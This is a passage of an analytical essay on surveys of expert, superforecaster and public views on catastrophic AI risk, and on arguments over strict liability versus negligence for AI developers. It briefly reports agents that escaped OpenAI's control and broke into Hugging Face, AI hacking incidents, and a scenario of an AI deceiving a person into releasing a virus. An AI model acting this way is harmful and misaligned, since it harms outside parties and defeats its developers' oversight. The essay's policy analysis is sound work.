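With a 10 per cent response rate, the results could be misleading if worried researchers were keener to reply. If researchers who would give at least a 10 per cent chance were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, their true share would be about 34 per cent, not 51, which is still a large minority. In the journal version of the 2023 paper, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues checked for such bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates, though this can't fully rule out differences in opinion within each group. The bias could also run the other way. *Artificial General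 Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. The 2024 survey probably also included too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew on.

The wording of a question can greatly change the answers. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when every occupation would become automatable, the date moved to 2098. The answers about extinction varied much less with the wording, but Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how AI Impacts framed the question. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio.hu also describes,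 only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. The two results are compatible, since a person can think extinction has a 10 per cent chance and still worry more about something happening now.

An expert in AI may also know little about its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety research were the least concerned about catastrophe. Perhaps learning about the arguments makes people worry, or worried people are more likely to seek them out.

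### Experts and superforecasters

The nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute compares experts' forecasts with those of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting many kinds of events. In one of its early projects, experts gave a 6 per cent chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and superforecasters gave 1 per cent. The institute's Ezra Karger reported these figures in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, but cautioned that nobody really knows how to elicit such forecasts.

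Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers two possible AI disasters. The smaller kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The larger kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute surveyed its current panel in May and June 2026. The table gives the median forecasts. The overall figures for the larger disaster come from Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article.

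| AI disaster | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, by 2050 | 62% | 70% |
| More than a tenth of humanity, by 2030 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| More than a tenth of humanity, by 2050 | 2% | 0.88% |
| More than a tenth of humanity, by 2100 | 5% | 2.4% |

Superforecasters give the smaller disaster a slightly higher probability than experts do, and the larger one less than half the probability experts give it. They differ from the experts mainly over how often a serious accident would turn into a global one, so they are not simply sceptics about AI risk. Some of the superforecasters expected warning events to lead to protective rules before a global catastrophe could happen.

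Part of the uncertainty concerns how capable AI will become. The median expert puts the chance of the larger disaster by 2100 at 2 per cent if progress is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. Forecasters also disagree about how fast progress will be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which AI forecasting experts gave a 20 per cent chance that progress in the next few years would compress six years of advances into two, while superforecasters gave 8 per cent.

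But different expectations about the speed of AI progress can't fully explain the gap between experts and superforecasters. When the institute asked both groups to assume rapid progress, each group's estimate of the larger disaster roughly doubled, so the experts' estimate was still about twice as high.

Experts disagree with one another far more than these medians suggest. In their paper on the institute's panel, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. Surveying more experts wouldn't reduce either, though more evidence might.

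In an earlier project, Forecasting Research Institute researchers brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI to work through their differences. The concerned group, all of them experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent, about 170 times lower. The institute chose these participants because they disagreed, so the gap doesn't show how far apart informed people usually are.

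Groups whose estimates differ this widely can still agree on what to do. Suppose a precaution costs $40 million once and halves the chance of a $1 trillion disaster. It prevents $600 million of expected harm if that chance is 0.12 per cent, and $100 billion if it is 20 per cent, so both groups should support it. They would disagree about it only if it cost between $600 million and $100 billion.

### How bad, and by what route

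Much of the apparent disagreement about probability comes from different definitions of a catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 with the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings, see each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts rated 24 risks over three rounds, and gave 18 of them at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments took no new precautions. The highest figure was 21.5 per cent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design.

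That is about 70 times the median expert's forecast for 2030 in the table above. However, Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable intangible damage, such as to democracy. This is a much lower threshold than the deaths of a tenth of humanity, or more than 800 million people. An expert could consistently think that a $100 billion cyberattack was fairly likely by 2030 and that 800 million deaths were not. Saeri and colleagues also warn that their figures are averages of subjective beliefs, not measured frequencies, and that a small change in the definitions could move some risks across the 10 per cent threshold.

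Experts also expect different causes. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought the smaller disaster would most likely come from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, with military systems the next most likely cause. For the larger one, participants mentioned engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons, nuclear escalation and a rogue AI. One of the less worried participants thought deaths on that scale would probably involve human decisions, even if AI played a supporting role.

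Respondents to the AI Impacts survey were also more concerned about people misusing AI than about the goals of the AI itself. About 70 per cent had substantial or extreme concern about AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. The most common worry, at 83 per cent, was false information such as deepfakes.

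Some critics doubt that anyone has described a believable route to extinction. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project suggested that a much smarter AI could trick a person into building and releasing a virus. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, replied that making a working pathogen requires getting the sequence, temperature and order of many steps right, and that an attempt would probably fail. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, complained that the predictions were too vague to disprove. Her complaint applies better to predictions of extinction than to predictions of break-ins by AI agents, which have already happened.

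The Third Restatement's test for strict liability may exclude deliberate misuse, so the cause of a catastrophe matters for liability even when the death toll is the same. Two experts who agree on the probability of an AI-assisted pandemic could still disagree about whether strict liability would apply.

### What the public believes

Polls suggest that the idea of an AI catastrophe is now mainstream. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53 per cent chose "somewhat" or "very" likely, and that 63 per cent said the same about AI becoming too advanced for humans to control. In the same survey, 85 per cent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

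The polling firm Public First asked a similar question in six countries for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026, polling more than 2,000 people in each. According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, a Ukrainian report on the poll, between 55 and 65 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. On average, 12 per cent thought it almost certainly would, while between 22 and 33 per cent thought the danger was very low or non-existent. The resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had put AI extinction in the headlines a week earlier and may have raised the figures, but YouGov had found similar fears almost a year before.

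These answers are hard to turn into probabilities. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public how likely an AI disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage was by 2050, the median answer was 35 per cent. The destruction of humanity would meet that threshold, so the two results seem inconsistent if a majority calls human destruction "likely". The different samples and the institute's deadline may explain some of the gap. People may also use "likely" to mean that a possibility worries them, without having particular odds in mind.

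The public is not always more pessimistic than experts about AI. It was much less pessimistic about the institute's smaller disaster, but much more pessimistic about AI in general. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared the Pew Research Center's 2024 surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. In these surveys, 56 per cent of experts but only 17 per cent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. About half of the public (51 per cent) were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 15 per cent of experts.

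Despite that gap, about six in ten of the public and 56 per cent of the experts worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. The public sample was nationally representative. The experts were authors and presenters at 21 conferences who chose to respond, so the expert results represent only those who responded.

### Letters, resignations and personal estimates

Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* reports that in 2026 more than 1,250 AI researchers, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Information Age describes the letter as a plea to slow down, but the passages it quotes are more cautious, warning that the world "may need the option to buy time" and lacks the tools to control the pace of development. Someone could sign that without believing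 that a slowdown was necessary yet.

The letter shows that some insiders are concerned, but not what share of researchers are, because nobody counted those who read it and declined to sign. The 1,250 signatories equal about 6 per cent of the number of researchers AI Impacts tried to survey, although the two groups are not the same. Researchers who didn't sign may have disagreed, worried about their jobs or never seen the letter.

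Personal estimates have the same limitation, and they often cover different time frames or conditions, so averaging the three below would be meaningless. Evan Hubinger, who leads safety research at Anthropic, gave a greater than 10 per cent chance of human extinction from AI within a decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He also said that the risk from present models was low, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50 per cent with no deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 per cent within three years, but only if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

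According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe from AI within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", which is a reason to give the figure limited weight.

Coxon claimed that executives who sound measured in public express fear in private. A confidential survey of staff at the leading companies could test that. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Company researchers may see evidence that academics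 can't, or people who expect explosive growth may choose to work at those companies.

### What to do, and who should pay

Researchers who accept the risk still disagree about how fast AI should be developed. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 34 per cent were most optimistic about a faster pace over the next five years, 34 per cent about a slower one and 29 per cent about the current one. They agreed much more about safety research, which 72 per cent wanted to see more of.

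Opinion may have shifted since then. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in early October 2026. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, says nearly 40 per cent wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes the same survey, puts the share who would slow or stop it at more than half. About 64 per cent thought it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, yet 48.5 per cent expected AI's long-term effects to be good. The sample is too small to establish a trend.

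Public support for a pause in AI development depends on how pollsters ask. In the six countries Politico polled, 45 to 51 per cent wanted to pause development to reduce the risks, while 31 to 40 per cent wanted to continue for the benefits. The firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely American voters about a specific bill that would temporarily pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence, and 68 per cent supported it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, which reports on a September 2026 poll, found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

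There is much less polling on liability itself. In April 2026, Wired reported an advocacy group's poll in which 90 per cent of Illinois respondents opposed exempting AI companies from liability. Even if the sponsor's choice of question inflated the figure, few people seem to support immunity. But someone who opposes immunity could favour negligence, strict liability or anything in between. To find out which standard people prefer, a pollster would have to ask whether a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution should still pay damages.

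In a study by Saeri and colleagues, experts assigned the most responsibility for addressing AI risks to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI. Saeri and colleagues used "responsibility" to mean a mixture of who can prevent a harm, who ought to prevent it, and whose failure to act would let it happen. None of these determines who should compensate the victims.

AI companies whose leaders share a belief in the risk can still disagree about liability. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI supported the Illinois immunity bill and Anthropic opposed it.

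### Where opinion has converged

Experts and the public now broadly agree that catastrophic AI risk should be taken seriously. Most surveyed researchers give it more than a negligible chance, most people in several countries say they fear it, and majorities of both American experts and the American public worry about too little regulation. Experts and superforecasters think an AI disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage is more likely than not by 2050. A disaster of that size is much closer to the Future of Life Institute's threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion than to human extinction, although some such disasters would involve military systems or other AI that the institute's bill doesn't cover.

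Experts and the public now agree that there is a risk, but they have not agreed on the probability of the worst outcomes, whether misuse or loss of control is the greater danger, or how quickly to develop more capable systems. The polls also don't show whether people think a careful developer should pay damages.

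## The argument that strict liability needs agreement about the risk

Whether partial agreement is enough depends on why strict liability would need agreement at all. Abungu and colleagues argued in 2024 that without agreement about the risk, strict liability for advanced AI is hard to justify and unlikely to pass. They think highly capable AI carries a significant risk of global catastrophe, and they wanted others who share that worry to give up on strict liability and work out what a careful developer's legal duties should be.

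Their essay contains three arguments, from analogy, fairness and political feasibility. The arguments from analogy and feasibility rely on the lack of consensus, but the argument from fairness would apply even if everyone agreed about the risk.

### The argument from analogy

People who favour strict liability for AI often point to activities that the law already treats that way. Weil starts from blasting and pet tigers, and others cite trains, pipelines, industrial chemicals or nuclear power. Abungu and colleagues think the comparisons fail, for roughly these reasons:

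1. The dangers of activities under strict liability have already materialised.
2. Experts and the public agree about those dangers.
3. The people who create the dangers typically do so for their own benefit.
4. Advanced AI has not caused a global catastrophe, people disagree about the risk that it will, and it could benefit society far beyond its makers' profits.
5. So the comparisons give no reason to put AI under strict liability.

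In support of the first premise, they note that the Victorian judges who created the doctrine had seen such dangers materialise. But a common-law case begins with a harm, so an AI system will have injured somebody or damaged something by the time a judge has to classify frontier AI. The premise is more of an obstacle for a legislature that wants to act before any harm occurs. Even so, Congress made compensation for severe reactor accidents effectively no-fault in 1966, before any such accident had occurred at an American nuclear power station.

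The claim that AI's dangers are hypothetical became weaker in 2026, when OpenAI lost control of agents that broke into Hugging Face. The incident harmed an outsider, but it was not a catastrophe. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the incidents recently disclosed by leading AI companies involved no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion. The claim is therefore a much weaker objection to Aguirre's proposal, which covers any harm from highly capable, general and autonomous systems. It still applies to Tsalidis's model bill, which covers only catastrophes.

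The premise about agreement is true of blasting and tigers but not of nuclear power, since the government's own estimates of the odds were still very far apart in 1966. Abungu, answering a reader's comment, accepted the nuclear comparison only "partially". He asked why the shared feature should matter most when others, such as AI's potential benefits to humanity, might set the two apart. That's a fair question, but it also applies to the argument he and his colleagues make. They criticise supporters of strict liability for not explaining how they choose which similarities count, yet they say little about why consensus should matter in law.

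Defenders of this argument could reply that in 1966 people at least agreed on what a bad reactor accident would do, since Hiroshima had shown the effects of radiation. AI has come closer to that weaker kind of agreement, now that most experts and much of the public take the risk seriously. But experts still disagree about whether to expect misuse or loss of control, whereas nobody in 1966 doubted that the danger from a reactor was a radiation leak.

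Strict liability also exists where nobody sees an unusual danger. If a bottle of lemonade explodes because of a hidden crack in the glass, the company that sold it is strictly liable, even though everyone considers bottled drinks safe. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) calls this rule for manufacturing defects truly strict and a viable path for AI. A commenter on the essay added two American no-fault schemes as examples. Workers' compensation covers injuries in quiet offices as well as on building sites, and a federal programme compensates people for vaccine injuries, although most experts consider vaccines very safe. The commenter admitted that both schemes are set up differently from a lawsuit, but neither depends on people agreeing that the activity is especially dangerous.

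Consensus therefore often accompanies strict liability for dangerous activities, but strict liability doesn't require it. Tsalidis's bill doesn't treat it as a requirement either. The bill's proposed findings are that there is a high risk of grave harm, that reasonable care can't eliminate that risk, and that only a small number of companies profit. None of them concerns what experts or the public believe, although legislators would have to find them convincing enough to vote for the bill.

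The contrast between private and public benefit is weak, because blasting helps to build tunnels and nuclear power stations supply electricity to millions of people. Abungu and colleagues also stress that AI, unlike trains, reactors and chemicals, is autonomous. But a tiger is autonomous too, and its keeper is strictly liable partly because nobody can be sure what it will do.

Earlier disagreement also matters less once an accident has happened. Suppose a judge gives equal weight to pessimists, who put the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in 100, and optimists, who put it at 1 in 100,000. If a disaster occurs in the first year, the judge should then be 99.9 per cent confident that the pessimists were right. In practice the inference would be weaker, because the accident might reflect one company's carelessness rather than a danger in the whole activity.

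Under a statute like the model bill, the court wouldn't need to reconsider how likely the harm was. The victim would have to prove the harm and its cause. Experts might still disagree about the cause, for example about whether a terrorist could have made a pathogen without a chatbot's help, but that dispute would be about what happened, and it would arise under negligence too.

### Fairness to developers and to victims

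The argument from fairness starts from the developer's position:

1. No developer can guarantee how its model will behave after other people start using it.
2. Advanced AI could greatly benefit society.
3. Given both of these facts, it is unfair to make a developer pay for harm that it took every reasonable step to prevent.
4. So strict liability for advanced AI is unfair.

Abungu and colleagues support the third premise by comparing AI accidents to indirect discrimination, where a rule that looks neutral disadvantages one group without anyone intending it. They say that in most countries the accused can try to justify the rule before a court decides on liability. They argue that if the law allows a justification for something as serious as discrimination, it should allow one for AI accidents.

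The comparison supports their own proposal more than it supports ordinary negligence, because the accused has to offer the justification. It also leaves out the fact that somebody has to bear the loss from an accident. If an AI agent wrecks a wholesaler's servers and its careful developer doesn't pay for the $2 million loss, the wholesaler does, even though the wholesaler was careful too.

A commenter replied, in essence, that every way of handling harm to third parties is unfair to someone, so the argument works only if unfairness to AI companies is worse than unfairness to the people they harm. Abungu agreed that any regime will be unfair to somebody, but he thought strict liability would be *unreasonably* unfair because it ignores the circumstances, which a fault rule takes into account.

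However, a fault rule mainly considers the developer's circumstances. The wholesaler had no dealings with the developer, earned nothing from the agent and could not have tested it. The developer chose to release the agent knowing that it could not guarantee the agent's behaviour, which the wholesaler did not know. The developer can also spread the cost of accidents across its customers through higher prices. It therefore seems fairer to make the developer pay when the victim is a bystander like the wholesaler. The case is closer when the victim is a customer who knew that the agent was unreliable and used it anyway.

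Developers have a stronger objection, which is that strict liability makes what they pay depend on luck. Suppose two companies take the same care and release equally risky models, but only one of the models causes a $1 billion accident. Under strict liability, that company pays $1 billion and the other pays nothing. Insurance would even this out if the companies could buy enough of it. A lower cap on liability would also reduce the difference. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours strict liability for developers only for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents, with the liability capped and placed on developers alone.

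A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI responds to the premise about social benefit by arguing that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, so building a system should still be profitable if it does more good than harm. This is true only if the developer can charge for enough of the good. Suppose that releasing a model would earn the developer $2 billion, give everyone else another $6 billion of benefits and cause $3 billion of expected harm. Society would gain $5 billion from the release, but under strict liability the developer would expect to lose $1 billion, so it would not release the model.

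Ramakrishnan defends negligence partly for this reason. He worries that stricter rules would suppress benefits that developers can't capture, such as those from widely useful defensive tools. But negligence can lead to the opposite mistake. If the benefit to everyone else were only $500 million, the release would lose society $500 million, but a careful developer would go ahead under negligence because it would still earn $2 billion. Which mistake is more likely depends on how much of a model's value goes to people who don't pay for it. A government could also subsidise especially valuable uses while still making developers pay for accidents.

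Developers may be tempted to claim more certainty about the benefits than about the harms. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) warns against presuming that developers can accurately predict good outcomes while their lawyers argue that harm is unpredictable. If nobody knows what a model will do, its benefits are uncertain too.

Philosophical principles may not settle the dispute. Ramakrishnan observes that both tort law and ordinary moral thought are "deeply torn" about when fairness favours fault over strict liability. He also finds it plausible that, for gigantic risks such as a biological catastrophe, preventing harm and providing benefits matter much more than fairness between litigants.

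Agreement about the risk matters to this argument only because it gives developers warning. Holding a developer liable for a danger that nobody had pointed out could be unfair. But companies whose leaders have signed a statement about the risk of human extinction from AI can hardly claim that they weren't warned.

### Could strict liability pass?

The feasibility argument is about which laws are worth campaigning for:

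1. Governments want to lead in AI for economic and military reasons, so they are reluctant to burden their own companies.
2. They are unlikely to accept strict liability without a consensus that the risk is very high, and no such consensus exists.
3. Strict liability therefore has less than a 15 per cent chance of success.
4. People worried about AI should push for proposals with more than a 40 per cent chance, such as clearer duties of care.

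Abungu and colleagues' best evidence was the European Commission's draft AI Liability Directive. The European Parliament and others had recommended strict liability, but the Commission proposed a slightly modified fault rule, partly because it didn't accept that the risk was so high. The Commission later withdrew the draft, so a milder proposal can fail too.

The 15 per cent figure is a guess with no stated deadline or jurisdiction. A proposal that is unlikely to pass in any one place may be much more likely to pass somewhere. If 20 legislatures each had an independent 2 per cent chance of adopting strict liability, there would be a 33 per cent chance of at least one adopting it. Legislatures influence each other, so the true figure would differ, but American states in particular can act separately.

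The 40 per cent threshold also doesn't account for how much harm each law would prevent. If strict liability would prevent three times as much harm as a new set of duties, a 15 per cent chance of getting it is worth slightly more than a 40 per cent chance of getting the duties. Abungu and colleagues would presumably answer that well-designed duties would prevent about as much harm as strict liability, but then their case depends mainly on proving that, and less on the odds of adoption.

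A commenter questioned the premise about international competition, because courts usually apply the law of the place where the harm occurred. A Chinese company that sold AI in the United States would therefore face the same rule there as an American one. Abungu replied that Britain's government still worries that some liability rules would discourage AI companies from having offices there. Governments may act on that fear even if it is mistaken, and that is enough to support his argument. Collecting damages from a foreign developer with no American assets is the harder problem.

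Politicians have become more interested in liability since 2024. The AI LEAD Act, a bill two US senators introduced in September 2025, includes strict liability among its grounds for suing developers, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*. So does a Republican senator's discussion draft, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). A New Jersey bill would make chatbot providers liable for injuries to users even if the providers took all reasonable care. It cleared an Assembly committee on 19 October 2026, according to Landes's *New Jersey Wants to Make AI Companies Pay $5,000 for Every Violation*.

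Supporters of these bills can argue from ordinary injuries instead of catastrophe. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), a statement from his office, Senator Josh Hawley compared AI to a toy car that breaks and injures a child. Voters who have never thought about human extinction can accept that reasoning. Strict liability might therefore win support without the consensus that Abungu and colleagues thought it needed.

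But a strict liability bill may work more like negligence in practice. According to *Law Proofing the Future*, American product liability moved toward negligence for defective designs and warnings. This supports Abungu and colleagues' prediction that judges would bring fault back into any strict liability regime. The prediction is less convincing for Tsalidis's bill, which would not require victims to prove a defect.

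Abungu and colleagues had acknowledged that harmful events might make strict liability more likely to be adopted. After the break-ins of 2026, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced a bill that would apply a fault rule to hacking by AI agents. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to install reasonable safeguards. So even senators angry about actual incidents chose the kind of law Abungu and colleagues had recommended. President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation, which makes any federal law harder to pass.

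Events in 2026 have therefore weakened the feasibility argument but not refuted it. Strict liability for AI is under consideration, mostly for ordinary injuries, but a fault standard still seems easier to win support for. The argument also concerns what campaigners should ask for this year, not whether strict liability would be a good rule.

### Making the developer prove its care

Unless someone clearly intended the harm, Abungu and colleagues would keep liability based on fault but reverse the burden of proof, so that the developer would have to prove it took care.

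Strict liability would help victims who can't see what happened inside an AI company. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that many AI developers reveal too little about their safety measures and testing for outsiders to verify their claims or establish liability after an accident.

Suppose that in 100 accidents, the evidence shows that the developer was careless in 40 and careful in 30, and is inconclusive in the other 30. Victims win 40 cases under ordinary negligence, 70 under a reversed burden and 100 under strict liability. If the developer was in fact careful in half of the inconclusive cases, a reversed burden makes 15 careful developers pay and strict liability makes 45 pay. The reversed burden, which is Abungu and colleagues' rule, is therefore fairer to careful developers than strict liability, but it doesn't fully meet their own standard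 of fairness.

The rule should also encourage developers to test their models and keep the results. Ramakrishnan worries that fear of lawsuits discourages them from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, since whatever they find may help a plaintiff. But a developer that has to prove it took care needs some test results. It may still avoid experiments that no court would expect, especially if the results might be alarming.

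Reversing the burden of proof doesn't help the 30 victims of developers that can prove they were careful. It also leaves developers free to ignore harm that their activity causes despite reasonable care, which was Shavell's main objection to negligence. Victims with smaller losses may still not sue. If a shopkeeper loses $50,000 and expects to spend $200,000 rebutting the developer's experts, she has little reason to sue. A commenter argued that for low and moderate losses like hers, the realistic choice is between strict liability and immunity in practice.

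Sometimes neither side has evidence of what the user and the AI said to each other. *Acting with AI* (2026) generally favors assigning liability based on how a person and an AI system planned an action together, but it accepts that strict liability compensates victims better when evidence of their interaction is unavailable. Reversing the burden of proof would also help these victims, unless the developer could prove from other records that it took care.

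### Whether duties of care also need agreement

Reversing the burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is unclear, but a court still has to decide what proper care is. If it requires developers to prove that their precautions were adequate, and experts doubt that any known precautions are, every developer will fail and the rule becomes strict liability in practice. If it accepts whatever other AI companies do, most developers will avoid liability.

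Abungu and colleagues think that skeptics underestimate courts' ability to set such standards. American courts have dealt with complex engineering evidence about the safety of a chainsaw and, in another case, with difficult medical and actuarial evidence. Experts can help write the duties. Abungu added in a comment that a judge doesn't need to be certain, only more convinced than not, and that he hoped new research from Google DeepMind and others would help define the duties.

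Courts can understand technical evidence, but a chainsaw is easier to assess than a frontier model because engineers know how chainsaws injure people and can test whether a different guard would have helped. One commenter, who had worked in chemical engineering and pharmaceuticals, wrote that those industries follow a very long "book" of rules developed through decades of harsh lessons. AI has no comparable rules, and the commenter supported strict liability until it does. Something close to this happened with aviation.

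A fault rule also depends on an estimate of the risk, through the Hand formula, so experts who disagree about the odds of catastrophe will often disagree about which precautions were worth taking. Under a strict liability statute, a court can decide who caused the harm without settling that disagreement. So a lack of consensus is, if anything, a bigger problem for the fault rule that Abungu and colleagues prefer than for strict liability.

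Some duties require very little agreement about the risk. Almost everyone would accept that a developer testing an agent's hacking skills should keep it off the public internet, because the precaution is easy and the danger is now familiar. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* reports that industry standards are emerging for risk analysis, outside audits and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A court could treat these standards as a minimum.

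The hard cases involve expensive precautions, such as delaying a model for a year so its developer can understand it better. If Weil is right that courts would check only for the usual safeguards, they would enforce the duties the industry already agrees on and avoid those that matter most for catastrophic risk. A legislature could impose stronger duties, but it would need to be convinced of both the danger and the remedy.

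Saeri and colleagues point out that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and would probably require precautions. Most of the risks in their survey reached that level. This is an argument for making developers reduce the risk, but it doesn't settle who should pay if a developer follows the rules and a catastrophe happens anyway.

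### Public support for an exceptional burden

A better version of Abungu and colleagues' argument would appeal to democracy instead of legal precedent. Strict liability for catastrophes would single out a few companies and make them pay for enormous losses however careful they had been. A legislature should have public support before it imposes such an unusual burden. People disagree about the size of the risk, and nobody has asked them whether a careful developer should pay, so on this argument the legislature should wait or choose something milder.

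The history of nuclear power doesn't refute this version, because an elected Congress passed the law and later renewed it. The incidents of 2026 don't refute it either, since the public could be alarmed by them and still think developers should pay only when they were careless.

Still, the argument requires less agreement than Abungu and colleagues had in mind. Legislatures pass laws by majority vote, and people can support a law for different reasons. One voter might want strict liability because she expects a catastrophe, and another because he believes companies should pay for any damage they do, even if he thinks a catastrophe very unlikely. Schonander and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, note that Americans' concerns about AI don't follow party lines, and argue that laws focused on catastrophic and consumer harms could attract support from both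 parties. They don't show that voters would support strict liability in particular.

Waiting for agreement also burdens people who had no say. Under negligence, the victims of a careful developer bear their own losses. No legislature voted to apply that rule to frontier AI; courts developed it for other activities. If the law needs public support before it places an exceptional burden on developers, it's hard to see why developers don't need public support before they place an exceptional risk on everyone else. A legislature could reduce the burden on developers by capping liability, as Congress did for nuclear power, although a cap would leave more of the largest losses with victims or taxpayers.

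The democratic argument is stronger against strict liability imposed by courts. A judge who declared frontier AI abnormally dangerous would impose it without a vote, based on evidence from a single case. Legislators could override the ruling by statute, but developers would be strictly liable until then.

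## The argument that disagreement is a reason for liability

Abungu and colleagues think strict liability should wait until people agree about the risk. Weil starts from the same disagreement and reaches almost the opposite conclusion. He thinks it makes liability more useful than the alternatives, which are safety rules and licences. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Experts, officials and the public disagree deeply about how large AI's risks are.
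2. Safety rules and licences impose costs before any harm occurs, so choosing them requires agreement about the size of the risk and about what is worth spending to reduce it.
3. Rules also require officials to know which precautions work.
4. Liability charges a developer only for harm that has occurred, so it requires neither prior agreement nor official knowledge of what works.
5. Liability therefore suits contested risks better than rules or licences do.

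The point about knowing which precautions work comes from Weil's interview with Filan. Filan took it to imply that regulation makes most sense if AI companies don't know what they are doing and the regulator does, and that liability looks better if everyone is equally unsure or the companies know more.

Disagreement makes it hard to choose rules well, but governments can still choose them, as American officials did for nuclear reactors. Disagreement matters little when a precaution is easy to take, such as keeping an agent offline during a hacking test. It is a bigger obstacle to requiring burdensome precautions, such as delaying a release for a year, which might save many lives if the pessimists are right and achieve almost nothing if they are wrong.

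Liability changes who forecasts the risk and who loses money if the forecast is wrong, but someone still has to make the forecast. Weil writes that liability "scales automatically with risk", which is true for frequent harms. If one company's agents wreck twice as many servers as another's, the company pays about twice as much. But a disaster with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year has a 99 per cent chance of not happening in the next ten years. The company will probably pay nothing in that time, whether the true odds are 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1,000,000, and what it spends on safety meanwhile depends on what it believes the odds are.

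### One precaution, two experts

The company in the earlier example had $50 billion and could pay $40 million a year to halve the chance of a $1 trillion disaster. Suppose experts disagree about that chance. A pessimist puts it at 1 in 1,000 a year and a sceptic at 1 in 1,000,000, but both accept that the precaution would halve it.

| | Pessimist | Sceptic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected yearly loss without the precaution | $1 billion | $1 million |
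| Expected yearly loss with the precaution | $500 million | $0.5 million |
| Expected harm prevented | $500 million | $0.5 million |
| Cost of the precaution | $40 million | $40 million |
| Is it careless to skip the precaution? | Yes | No |

Under negligence, the verdict depends on which expert the court believes. The precaution is worth its cost if the chance of the loss is above 1 in 12,500, so the court only has to decide whether it is. A judge who weighted the two estimates by their credibility would require the precaution even if she gave the pessimist only an 8 per cent chance of being right, because the possible loss is so large. A jury that simply picked the more believable expert might find the company not liable.

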